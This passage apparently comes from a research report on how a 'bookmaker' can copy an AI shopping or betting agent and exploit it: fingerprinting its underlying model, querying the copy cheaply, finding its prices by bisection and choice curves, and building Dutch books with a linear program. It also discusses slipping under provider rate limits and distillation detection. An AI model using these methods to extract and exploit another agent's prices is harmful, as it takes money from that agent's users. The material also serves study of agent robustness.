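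Spoofing is also an attempt to move prices. US futures law has banned it since 2010, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A spoofer might display large orders to buy, wait for other people's programs to raise their prices, then sell to them and cancel the orders. A pinging order also disappears if nobody accepts it, but its sender is willing to trade, and the order never sits in the book where it could mislead anyone.

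The SEC's 2010 release doesn't treat pinging or order anticipation as misconduct in itself. Either becomes illegal if the trader breaches a duty to a large investor or misuses confidential information about the investor's orders. The release requests comments on whether the SEC should restrict pinging, but it is not a rule.

The SEC has been stricter about schemes like the Norwegian one. Some dealers promise to match the best price on the public market. A trader can raise the best bid by posting a small buy order at a high price, then sell many shares to the dealer at that price. In 2006, the SEC upheld disciplinary action for similar conduct, which it considered manipulative.

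The Norwegian judgment also gives limited protection in Norway. In *Robotsaken*, a talk a month later, the prosecutor Knudsen (2012) asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other side is a robot. He thought courts would have to assess each case individually, and noted that a new EU regulation on market abuse was coming.

### Defences against probing

The simplest defence is to divide an order less predictably, for example by trading according to volume instead of the clock, or when the market is busy. Hirschey's finding that anticipation is stronger when orders are harder to disguise suggests that disguise helps. CXO Advisory cautions that the evidence for these particular measures is more theoretical than practical. Van Kervel and Menkveld's results also suggest finishing an order within a few hours, before the fast traders change direction. (Strictly speaking,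 dividing an order misleads other people about demand and so falls within the wording of the Norwegian ban, but the Supreme Court thought it clear that legislators never meant to punish it.)

A fund can also set a minimum size for trades with its hidden order. If the minimum in the earlier example were 10,000 shares, a successful ping would cost the trader $200 instead of $2, and the trader would have to buy back 10,000 shares in a market that might be moving against it. But the fund would miss genuine sellers offering fewer shares.

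Other measures slow everyone down. In 2010, the SEC asked whether orders should have to last for at least one second, and whether exchanges could process them in batches once a second. Some exchanges have since introduced speed bumps, which delay incoming orders by a fraction of a millisecond. Clark-Joseph's results give some reason to expect that delays make testing less useful. The fast traders he studied learnt from what happened between their own order and the next one, and that information is less useful to anyone whose data arrive less often.

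### The cost of testing a live program

Each test of a live program puts money at risk. The eight accounts Clark-Joseph studied each spent about 7% of their profits on small orders, a cost they could spread over large trades. A trader with less to gain would not recover it. The cost also limits how thoroughly anyone can explore. A bookmaker who wanted to know which good an agent would choose from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten goods would have to make 45 real offers and accept the consequences of each. Someone with a copy could ask as many questions as the copy would answer.

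Live tests are also visible. The two Norwegians' trades repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange suspended trading in one of the shares. A manager at the bank DnB NOR also contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's derivatives. The exchange used the complete record of the tests to write a report that led to the prosecution.

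The target also changes during testing, partly because of the tests. A successful ping uses up some of the hidden order, and each purchase from Timber Hill's program changed the prices for the next one. To repeat an experiment, the traders first had to reverse the trade or wait for the prices to settle. In Clark-Joseph's model, a test result becomes less useful over time because passive traders may have changed their behaviour before the trader can act on it. A flaw in a program's rules lasts longer, but the owner can repair it without telling anyone. After Timber Hill did so, the two men's method no longer worked.

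## Obtaining a copy of an agent and the cost of querying it

Larsen and Veiby had to trade with Timber Hill's program to learn how it behaved, because the firm kept the code private. Studying an AI agent is often easier for an outsider, because many developers rent or download the language model their agent uses, and other people can rent or download the same model.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's prices can depend on every part of it, and outsiders can reproduce some parts much better than others.

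| Part | What it contains | What an outsider can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The weights of one particular release | The same model, if the outsider can identify it and get access to it |
| Settings | How random the answers are, and whether the model reasons before answering | The likely settings, by trying them |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | The exact text if the developer publishes it, otherwise a guess |
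| Tools | The actions the agent may request, with descriptions | Stand-ins that return invented results |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier sessions | Nothing without the user's data |
| User's instructions and budget | What to buy and how much to spend | Plausible guesses |

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) treats everything between the model and the public as one unknown layer. The answer to a query q is a random draw from s(LLM(q)), where LLM is the model and s stands for the settings, the system prompt and any extra procedure, such as looking up documents. A copy is exact only if both LLM and s match. For an agent with memory and a user's budget, s also differs between customers.

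A bookmaker who wants to exploit many customers may not need an exact copy of any one agent. A product's users usually share the same model and system prompt, so a copy with typical instructions and an empty memory may be close enough, though missing context can change its answers.

### Open weights, paid interfaces and finished products

If a company has released a model's weights, a bookmaker can download and run them on private hardware. No one else sees the queries or limits their number, and the weights never change.

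The copy may still differ from the live agent, because the companies that host open models run them differently. Some store the weights less precisely to save memory, some add their own text to every request, and some turn off reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 combinations of model and host on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. In 92 of them, the answers best matched the model the host claimed to run. In one of the other four, Parikh concluded that the host was running Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The host denied this but didn't explain why its bills matched Gemma 4's. On the day of the check, four out of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a host went to this one, so an agent that sent such requests could have answered consecutive questions with different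 models.

Other companies keep the weights private and sell access by the query. The bookmaker can write a system prompt, describe some tools, and get answers from the same model that agent developers use. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The answers may also depend on hidden text. When Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, Parikh was billed for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Parikh couldn't see the extra text or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's developer had added it. The extra text matters little if the copy reaches the model by the same route as the live agent, since both receive it.

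A company may also offer an agent only as a finished product, such as a shopping assistant in an app, without revealing the model or the system prompt. The bookmaker can open an account and question the product. This reproduces everything except other customers' memory and instructions, but the product may refuse questions unrelated to shopping, and some of its prices may show only in real purchases. The bookmaker can instead find out which model the product uses and build a copy around it. Pasquini and colleagues describe the same step for attackers, who can download the model or query it through its own interface instead of experimenting on the application.

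### Identifying the model

Asking an agent which model it uses is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered "DeepMind". They looked instead for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same for any one model, whatever its system prompt. Their program, LLMmap, sends eight such questions and passes the answers to a classifier trained on answers from known models. LLMmap identified the correct model version, out of 42, more than 95% of the time.

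Parikh's method uses no trained classifier and asks everyday questions, such as "Name a smell", each with a one-word answer. Parikh first put 96 of these to 94 models, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, Parikh gives each of the 94 a score, which is the sum over all the answers of

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)].

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer before, N is the number of times Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The candidate with the highest score is the best match. Suppose that one model answered "petrichor" to the question about smells seven times out of eight, another never did in eight tries, and V is 10. If the unknown model answers "petrichor", the probability of that answer is 7.1/9, or 0.79, for the first candidate and 0.1/9, or 0.011, for the second,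 a ratio of 71 to 1.

The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from 10 answers, 92.5% from 40, and 98.4% from 96. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. Parikh also reports that IRIS, a rival method that prompts models for coin tosses and random digits, reached 90% accuracy on 45 models with 16 queries.

System prompts make identification harder. With 14 of the models and 62 answers from each, Parikh's accuracy was 98% with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 86% with a made-up persona. A shopping agent's instructions are likely to be longer and stricter than either, so accuracy might fall further. The method also cannot return "none of these", so it assigns a model that Parikh hasn't profiled to its nearest relative.

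Ordinary conversation may be enough to identify an agent's underlying model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, used a few turns of conversation to identify which of six models an agent ran on, with 98% accuracy. Identifying the system prompt was much harder, since the same method needs about 1,000 sample conversations for every candidate prompt. They therefore trained a program to predict whether two conversations came from the same agent, and tested it on system prompts that were not in its training data. The chance that it scored a matching pair above a mismatched one was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50. It was about 0.93 on the public assistants of five airlines. The program doesn't reveal a system prompt, but a bookmaker could use a program like it to check whether a copy behaves like the finished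 product.

Billed token counts give weaker evidence. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method for recognising families of models from how many tokens they count in the same text. The method worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it, but on new ones it recognised only half of the related pairs that could be compared.

### What a copy offers that a person does not

Because every new session with a copy starts from the same point, a bookmaker can run experiments that are impossible with a person. To learn how an agent updates, the bookmaker can tell one session that it has snowed and another that it hasn't, and compare the agent's prices for a bet that a flight will be late. To learn whether the agent notices that it is losing money, the bookmaker can run a series of trades, delete the session and run the series again at different prices.

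The bookmaker can also ask 20 sessions the same question at once, each worded differently. The copy won't remember earlier questions, but a single question may make it suspect a test, since researchers have found that recent models often recognise evaluations.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various share price movements. They made 365,100 queries in all, and in their main set-up they put each question in a separate session. Of these queries, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When they repeated the questions, 95% of its answers were identical across all five attempts. With a model this consistent, a bookmaker could save money by repeating each question only two or three times. Other models may need more repeats, and a copy that answers differently each time has no single betting quotient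 to record.

### The cost of a preference map for 50 goods

Fifty goods make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Some models favor whichever option comes first, so the bookmaker should present each pair in both orders. If it asks about each pair ten times, five in each order, the map takes 12,250 queries.

The cost of a query depends on how much text it involves. For illustration, the table assumes round prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Real prices vary widely. Parikh found that hosts' prices for the same open model differed by a factor of up to thirty.

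| Set-up | Input tokens per query | Output tokens per query | Cost of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, short answer | 200 | 10 | $15 |
| The same, with 500 tokens of reasoning | 200 | 510 | $168 |
| The same, with 10,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions | 10,200 | 510 | $781 |

A more faithful copy therefore costs more. Some of the extra cost is avoidable, because providers such as Anthropic charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. If the discount were 90%, the last set-up would cost about $230.

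Researchers' actual spending falls in the same range. Parikh paid $7.20 for 36,918 calls to open models. At that rate, 12,250 calls would cost $2.40. For *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) spent about $800 on 20 models, including some of the most capable available. Each model made at least 2,520 choices between two tasks and then had to start on the task it chose, so the average choice cost at most 1.6 cents. At that rate, 12,250 choices would cost less than $200. Each of the eight E-mini accounts lost far more than $200 on its small orders every day.

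Ten repeats are enough to reveal strong preferences but not weak ones. A copy that has no preferences and chooses at random has a 22/1,024 chance, or about 2%, of picking the same good from a given pair at least nine times out of ten. Among 1,225 pairs, that would produce about 26 apparent preferences by luck. The bookmaker can check for these by repeating the questions for the pairs that look useful, which costs a few dollars at most in the cheaper set-ups.

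The cost also rises quickly with the number of goods. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs, about four times as many as 50 goods do. A bookmaker who wants to know how the agent's choices change with its budget has to pay for a separate map at each budget.

### Providers' limits on mass querying

A bookmaker who runs an open-weight model privately can keep querying it without anyone's permission, whereas a company that sells access to a model can slow or stop the queries.

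Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a spending cap of $500 a month for customers on the lowest standard tier, and a limit of 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. At those speeds, 12,250 short queries take between 3 and 12 minutes. The $781 map would exceed the monthly cap, so the bookmaker would have to wait for the next month or apply for a higher tier. New customers may have lower limits until they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud, and Anthropic also restricts how suddenly any customer's usage can grow. These rules would delay a map of 50 goods but wouldn't prevent it. Rate limits at the company hosting GPT-OSS-120B also forced Andrews and Sarkar to resend queries 2,459 times.

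Providers also look for customers who collect answers in bulk. Their main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It considered this a breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic says that a single prompt might look harmless, and that the signs of distillation are high volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive wording, and content valuable for training. It also looks for groups of accounts acting together, and has tightened its checks on some kinds of account.

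Queries for a preference map are also repetitive and narrow, but there are far fewer of them. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, involved more than 150,000 exchanges, about 12 times as many as a map of 50 goods requires. Questions about which of two goods a model prefers would also do little to help train a rival model. A provider might still notice the pattern, but it would have to distinguish the bookmaker from researchers such as Wang and colleagues, who ask very similar questions.

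Defences against distillation have improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Hiding the reasoning does little to stop a bookmaker, who needs only the final choice or price, but a ban would be more effective.

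Querying someone else's finished product may also require permission. Pasquini and colleagues warn that identifying the model behind an application without authorisation could violate privacy policies or confidentiality agreements, and they ran LLMmap only on applications they controlled.

### Changes of version

A preference map describes one version of an agent. White and colleagues point out that providers may change a model, its safety layers or its system prompt without telling anyone, and the developer of a finished product can rewrite the system prompt at any time. The map may then be wrong even though the product has the same name and looks the same to users.

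Parikh's results suggest that models are fairly stable while their names stay the same. Parikh questioned 14 of them again, between a few weeks and three months after the first time, and their most common answers were the same for 89% of the questions. Two halves of a single day's answers agreed less often, 84% of the time, because each half contained fewer answers. This test is coarse, and a model could pass it even if the value it placed on a particular good had changed.

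Models also become unavailable. Of the 106 models in Parikh's collection, three were no longer on OpenRouter by the second round of questions. A bookmaker with the weights of an open model can keep querying it after hosts withdraw it, but this is useful only while some live agent still runs on that model.

The bookmaker can check for a change of model by sending a few of the old questions to the live agent's provider again. At the average price Parikh paid, 40 one-word answers cost less than a cent. After a change, the bookmaker needs a new map, which costs between $15 and $781 in the 50-goods example. The old map is useless unless some customers still use the earlier version.

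## Finding an agent's prices and probabilities from its answers

Someone with a copy of an agent can learn its betting quotient for an event by asking for a number, reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, or offering bets at different prices and recording which ones it accepts. The same methods give its reservation price for a good. Asking for a number takes only one query, but an offer is closer to what the live agent will face.

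### Asking for a number

Andrews and Sarkar told their models to act as forecasters and return only a number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. When they put all 14 questions about a share into one query instead of using separate sessions, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent. A bookmaker looking for inconsistencies should therefore ask about one event at a time, if the live agent will also receive the bets one at a time.

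Treating an agent's stated probability as a price requires assuming that it is also the agent's betting quotient, which Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) call the fair-price assumption in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. This assumption can fail for a language model, which can give an event a probability of 0.6 in one session and, in the next, refuse to pay 0.55 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

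There is reason to doubt that models would bet at the probabilities they state. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, which should add up to 100%. When the user had supplied the answer, the total averaged between about 135% and 243%, depending on the measure of confidence. When the answer appeared as the model's own, it averaged between about 198% and 315%. Even at the lowest of these totals, an agent that bet at its stated confidences would pay about 1.35 for four bets that together return 1.

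### Reading token probabilities

Before it produces each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token it knows. The software then draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on a setting called temperature. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the answers "A" and "B" and τ is the temperature, the odds of A against B are

exp[(u(A) − u(B)) / τ].

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this to measure preferences between investments. They ask a model to choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter, A or B. With an open-weight model they can read the scores, so they need only one query to find the probability that it chooses A. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the scores of their best models, so for those Buchanan and Foster repeat the question and estimate the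 probability from the answers.

Token probabilities are easy to misuse. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "T" if an event would happen and "F" if it wouldn't, and one of their methods took the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. But a model that would put an event at 60% might answer "T" every time, which would make the token's probability close to 100%. Of the three methods they tried, this one matched the models' actual accuracy least well. A bookmaker can make better use of token probabilities by reading from them how likely the copy is to accept a particular offer.

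### Finding a price by bisection

Suppose the copy will buy a bet that pays 1 if some event happens at any price up to 0.61, but no higher. A bookmaker who doesn't know this limit can first offer the bet at 0.50, the middle of the range from 0 to 1. If the copy accepts, the limit is between 0.50 and 1, so the next offer is 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining interval.

| Offer | Price | Answer | Interval that contains the limit |
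|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | Yes | 0.5000 to 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | No | 0.5000 to 0.7500 |
| 3 | 0.6250 | No | 0.5000 to 0.6250 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Yes | 0.5625 to 0.6250 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | Yes | 0.5938 to 0.6250 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Yes | 0.6094 to 0.6250 |
| 7 | 0.6172 | No | 0.6094 to 0.6172 |

Each answer halves the interval, so after seven answers it is 1/128 of the original range, or about 0.008. Raising the price in steps of that size could take 127 offers. Each offer should go to a fresh session, because a copy that remembers turning down 0.75 may treat the next offer as haggling. A trader pinging a hidden order could also search this way, but each acceptance would be a real sale.

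This finds only the highest price at which the copy will buy. Like Gillies's share dealers, an agent may have a separate selling price. It might pay at most 0.55 for a bet but refuse to sell the same bet for less than 0.65. The bookmaker needs seven more offers, this time asking the copy to sell, to find its lowest selling price. The gap matters because a Dutch book that sells the agent every bet depends only on the agent's buying prices.

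To be safe, the bookmaker should sell to the agent at the lower end of each interval. If the agent's true limits are 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, this gives up at most 1/128 on each bet, and the guaranteed profit on the pair falls from 0.10 to no less than 0.084. Exploiting smaller inconsistencies takes more offers. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's stated probabilities would yield an average guaranteed profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. An error of 1/128 in the prices could eliminate that profit, whereas 12 answers locate each price to within 1/4,096.

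Finding the most a copy will pay for each of 50 goods takes 350 offers, compared with the 12,250 queries used to map pairs of goods in the earlier example. The offers cost about 44 cents in total at the prices assumed for a short question and answer. However, 50 prices always put the goods in a single order, so they can't reveal a preference cycle. Finding one requires asking the copy to choose between goods.

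Choices can also give the price of a single feature. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between travel options and fitted a multinomial logit model, which scores each option by adding up contributions from its features and its price. Dividing the amount a feature adds to the score by the amount one unit of money takes away gives the price the language model will pay for that feature. If a sea view adds 0.8 to a hotel room's score and each extra euro takes away 0.02, the view is worth 40 euros.

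### When the answers vary

Bisection can't recover from a wrong answer. If the copy refuses 0.50 by chance, every later offer will be below 0.50, and the result will be wrong however many more offers the bookmaker makes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven answers are right is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%. Making each offer five times and using the majority answer raises this to about 94%, but requires 35 queries.

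The chance of a wrong answer isn't the same at every price, though. A copy that would pay about 0.61 will almost always accept 0.20, but its answers at 0.60 may be close to a coin toss. It is more realistic to describe it by a choice curve, which gives the probability of acceptance at each price. A common form is

P(accept at price p) = 1 / (1 + exp[(p − q) / w]).

Here q is the price the copy accepts half the time, and w measures how gradually its acceptance rate falls as the price rises. If q is 0.61 and w is 0.05, the copy accepts a price of 0.51 about 88% of the time and a price of 0.71 about 12% of the time. The bookmaker makes offers at several prices and picks the q and w that make the recorded answers most probable.

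The number of queries needed depends on w. Even if every offer is made at q, the most informative price, the typical error in the estimate of q after n answers is about 2w/√n. Reducing the error to 0.004, half the width of the interval that bisection reached, takes about 625 answers if w is 0.05 but only six or seven if w is 0.005. If w is 0.05, mapping the 50 prices would take 31,250 queries and cost about $39. The bookmaker may also care more about prices the copy almost always accepts than about q, since an agent that accepts each of two bets half the time will accept both only a quarter of the time.

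Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted curves of this kind to choices between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100. A model's price for the gamble is the certain sum at which it is equally likely to choose either. With reasoning turned on, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B switched sharply between the options when the sum was close to the gamble's average payout, so bisection would work well on it. When told in the prompt to feel afraid, the same model almost never gambled at any of the amounts tested. In gambles that could also lose money, it refused every offer, so the researchers could not estimate a point of indifference.

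Some of the variation in a copy's answers comes from the temperature setting, and the bookmaker can remove it by setting the temperature to zero. The copy then gives the same answer each time, and its q doesn't change, because the scores for "yes" and "no" are equal at q whatever the temperature. This works for a model that answers immediately, if the provider allows it. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, the providers of GPT-5.6 and Claude didn't accept a temperature setting.

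When a model reasons before answering, its answer also depends on which line of reasoning it happens to follow. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. A bookmaker who generates the reasoning once and repeats only the final question will therefore underestimate how much the agent's answers vary. Averaging repeated answers made GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more coherent, because its answers hardly varied to begin with.

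### Methods borrowed from attacks on classifiers

Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers have worked on a similar problem for years. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's top answer, such as "cat", and looks for the smallest change to a picture that changes the answer. The pictures where the answer switches form the decision boundary. An agent's reservation price is also a decision boundary, between the offers it accepts and those it refuses.

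The early methods are now mostly of historical interest. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes two of them. The Boundary Attack (2018) moved randomly along the boundary to look for a point closer to the original picture. HopSkipJump (2020) used queries near the boundary to estimate which way to move, then bisected between the altered picture and the original to return to the boundary.

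Both need far more queries than a price does, because a price is a single number and the bisection step alone is enough to find it. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, so testing each one separately would take more than 150,000 queries. The attacks save queries by testing random combinations, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the Boundary Attack as extremely inefficient and says that methods that estimate a direction typically need many queries.

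*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers of structured data that moves further and further from its starting point until the answer changes, then bisects. This suits goods, because their prices have no natural upper limit. The bookmaker can offer a good at $10, $20, $40 and so on until the copy refuses, then search between the last two prices. Another 2025 method starts its search with information from other models. A bookmaker could similarly start from the prices of an earlier version of the agent.

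The methods for pictures become more relevant when an offer has several terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. The boundary is then a surface, and the bookmaker has to find out how the agent trades one term against another. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes RayS, an approach that doesn't estimate directions. It changes blocks of the picture's numbers together, keeps the changes that bring the boundary closer, and then moves to smaller blocks.

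Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model from its answers. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that this was possible for some services because they returned probabilities along with answers. The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. With d inputs, it has d weights and one constant. Each returned probability gives one equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover the whole classifier.

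The choice curve above is a logistic regression with one input, the price, so two queries are enough to find q if the bookmaker can see the copy's token probabilities. Suppose the copy accepts a price of 0.50 with probability 0.90 and a price of 0.70 with probability 0.142. The log odds of accepting fall from 2.2 to −1.8 and cross zero at a price of 0.61, which is q. Estimating q to within 0.004 from yes-or-no answers alone took 625 queries. The curve only approximates a language model's choices, so the bookmaker should check the result with a third price.

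In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extended model extraction to commercial language models, recovering the last layer of two small OpenAI models, a tiny part of each, for under $20. A bookmaker who can query a copy of an agent needs only the prices at which its answers change, and can find them without reconstructing the model.

### Do models accept the bets their probabilities imply?

Pal and colleagues tested this on forecasting questions from the website Metaculus. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of each event. Separately, they gave the models $100 and the market's odds, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%, and against it if the market's probability is 80%.

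At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models could do the arithmetic, since they bet exactly the right amounts when the event was a fair coin toss. The models saw the market's odds only when betting, which may have changed their estimates, but moving towards the market should have made them bet less, not switch sides. Their choice of side was about 90% correlated between two versions of the betting task, so their bets agreed with each other better than with their stated probabilities.

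Yamin and Wilder's group at Carnegie Mellon, with researchers at Microsoft, found a smaller discrepancy in newer models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, each with descriptions of 200 patients. They asked for the probability of an illness and, in a separate session, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model, reasoning level and task, the decision contained information about whether the patient was ill that the stated probability left out. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others.

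Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the most direct test. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments). Three questions asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. Four of the decisions were bets that gained r points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't, with r equal to 2, 4, 9 or 19. This is the same as buying a bet for 1/(r + 1) of the stake, so the four prices were 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

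For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all of a model's other answers combined. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also accepted bets at close to the right prices. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision that didn't mention betting.

The stronger models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment are newer than Pal and colleagues' models, but the designs also differ. Smolin and Wilder fixed the size of each bet and showed no market odds, so their models had less to work out. They never offered a bet at more than a third of the stake, so their results don't show whether a model that states a probability of 0.9 will pay 0.85 of the stake.

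An agent's reluctance to bet may come from risk aversion rather than a mistake. Buchanan and Foster estimated the risk attitudes of 12 models and found that all were risk averse. A risk-averse agent pays less for a bet than its probability suggests, and asks for more when selling. A Dutch book based on the agent's stated probabilities may therefore not exist at the prices it will pay. In the rain example, there is no Dutch book if the agent would pay at most 0.55 and 0.45.

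The bookmaker should therefore treat a stated probability as an estimate and check it with offers. Asking for the probability first doesn't save queries if the copy's answers are consistent. It takes one query to ask for the number, two to check that the limit is within 0.05 of it, and four to narrow the remaining 0.1 to less than 1/128, for a total of seven. But if the answers vary, the bookmaker can concentrate the offers near the stated number.

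### Truthful answers without payment

People may exaggerate or guess when their answers have no consequences, so economists design questions that make answering honestly in the person's interest. The most common design for finding prices is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The person names the most they would pay, and a random draw sets the price. They buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they named, and otherwise they don't buy.

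*PRISM-X* (2026) used a version of this to find out what people would pay for AI assistants, with the provider's cost as the price. Suppose a subscription is worth $6 a week to someone. If they name $3 and the price is $4, they don't get the subscription and miss a gain of $2. If they name $10 and the price is $8, they buy it and lose $2. Naming $6 avoids both outcomes, and being honest never raises the price, because the price doesn't depend on the figure they name.

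The argument assumes that the person wants the money and the goods. Yamin and colleagues note that researchers can't safely assume that a language model has any particular goal, and that it's difficult to offer one a credible reward in a simulation. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, had models bet an invented currency called LLMCoin. The study lists as a limitation that it did little to convince the models that LLMCoin mattered, and some models bet more than they had.

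Yamin and colleagues also told the models that each probability would be scored by its squared error, a rule under which an honest answer gets the best average score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the ordinary question, while Llama's changed considerably more. The small effect on the two stronger models doesn't show whether they were already reporting the probabilities they act on.

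In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models had to start on the task they chose, so the choice had consequences. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 10 or 20 items. They generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the model off after 300 tokens to save money, but they didn't tell it about this limit before it chose.

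It is uncertain whether these consequences matter to a model. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. A bookmaker doesn't need to settle this, because the copy only has to make the choices the live agent would make. The live agent spends its user's money, so it has none of its own at stake either.

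Wang and colleagues' design could also be adapted to question a shopping agent. The bookmaker can give the copy a budget, a shopping list and a stand-in for the tool that places orders, and then vary the price of one item. If the copy buys the item, it has to complete the rest of the list with the money left. Each trial takes more computation than a yes-or-no question, because the copy has to process the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole shopping trip. It therefore makes sense to find the copy's approximate price limit with simple questions first and run the full simulation only near that limit.

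## Computing a Dutch book from an agent's stated probabilities

A bookmaker who has an agent's prices still has to find a combination of bets that guarantees a profit, or establish that there isn't one. The rain example needed only two prices and a little arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar, who collected 14 related probabilities about each share, used a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables.

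### The linear program

The bookmaker first lists the events and works out which combinations of them are possible. Andrews and Sarkar call each possible combination an atom. If the events are "the home team wins", "the match is a draw" and "the home team wins or draws", the atoms are a home win, a draw and an away win. The incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j, and 0 if it doesn't.

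Let pᵢ be the agent's stated probability for event i, treated as its betting quotient, and bᵢ the bookmaker's stake. A positive stake means that the bookmaker buys the bet from the agent, and a negative stake means that the bookmaker sells it to the agent. If atom j occurs, the bookmaker's net payoff is

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The bookmaker wants the stakes that make the smallest of these payoffs as large as possible. Doubling every stake would double the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar require the absolute values of the stakes to sum to at most 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest payoff the bookmaker can guarantee within this limit. To put the problem in a form that standard software accepts, the bookmaker adds an unknown, t, and maximises it on the condition that the payoff in every atom is at least t.

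Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with one particularly incoherent set of answers about a share's next-day return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

| Event | Stated probability | Small fall | Small rise | Larger move either way | Bookmaker's stake |
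|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Small rise | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Either | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

The three middle columns are the incidence matrix, with the two kinds of larger move merged because these bets have the same payoffs for both. The bookmaker pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and collects 0.2722 for the third. If the share makes a small move, the bookmaker receives 1/3 on one bet and pays 1/3 on another. If it makes a larger move, no bet pays, so the bookmaker keeps about 0.011 in every case. The model also stated probabilities for 11 other events, but the best set of bets doesn't use them.

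### Distance from the nearest coherent forecast

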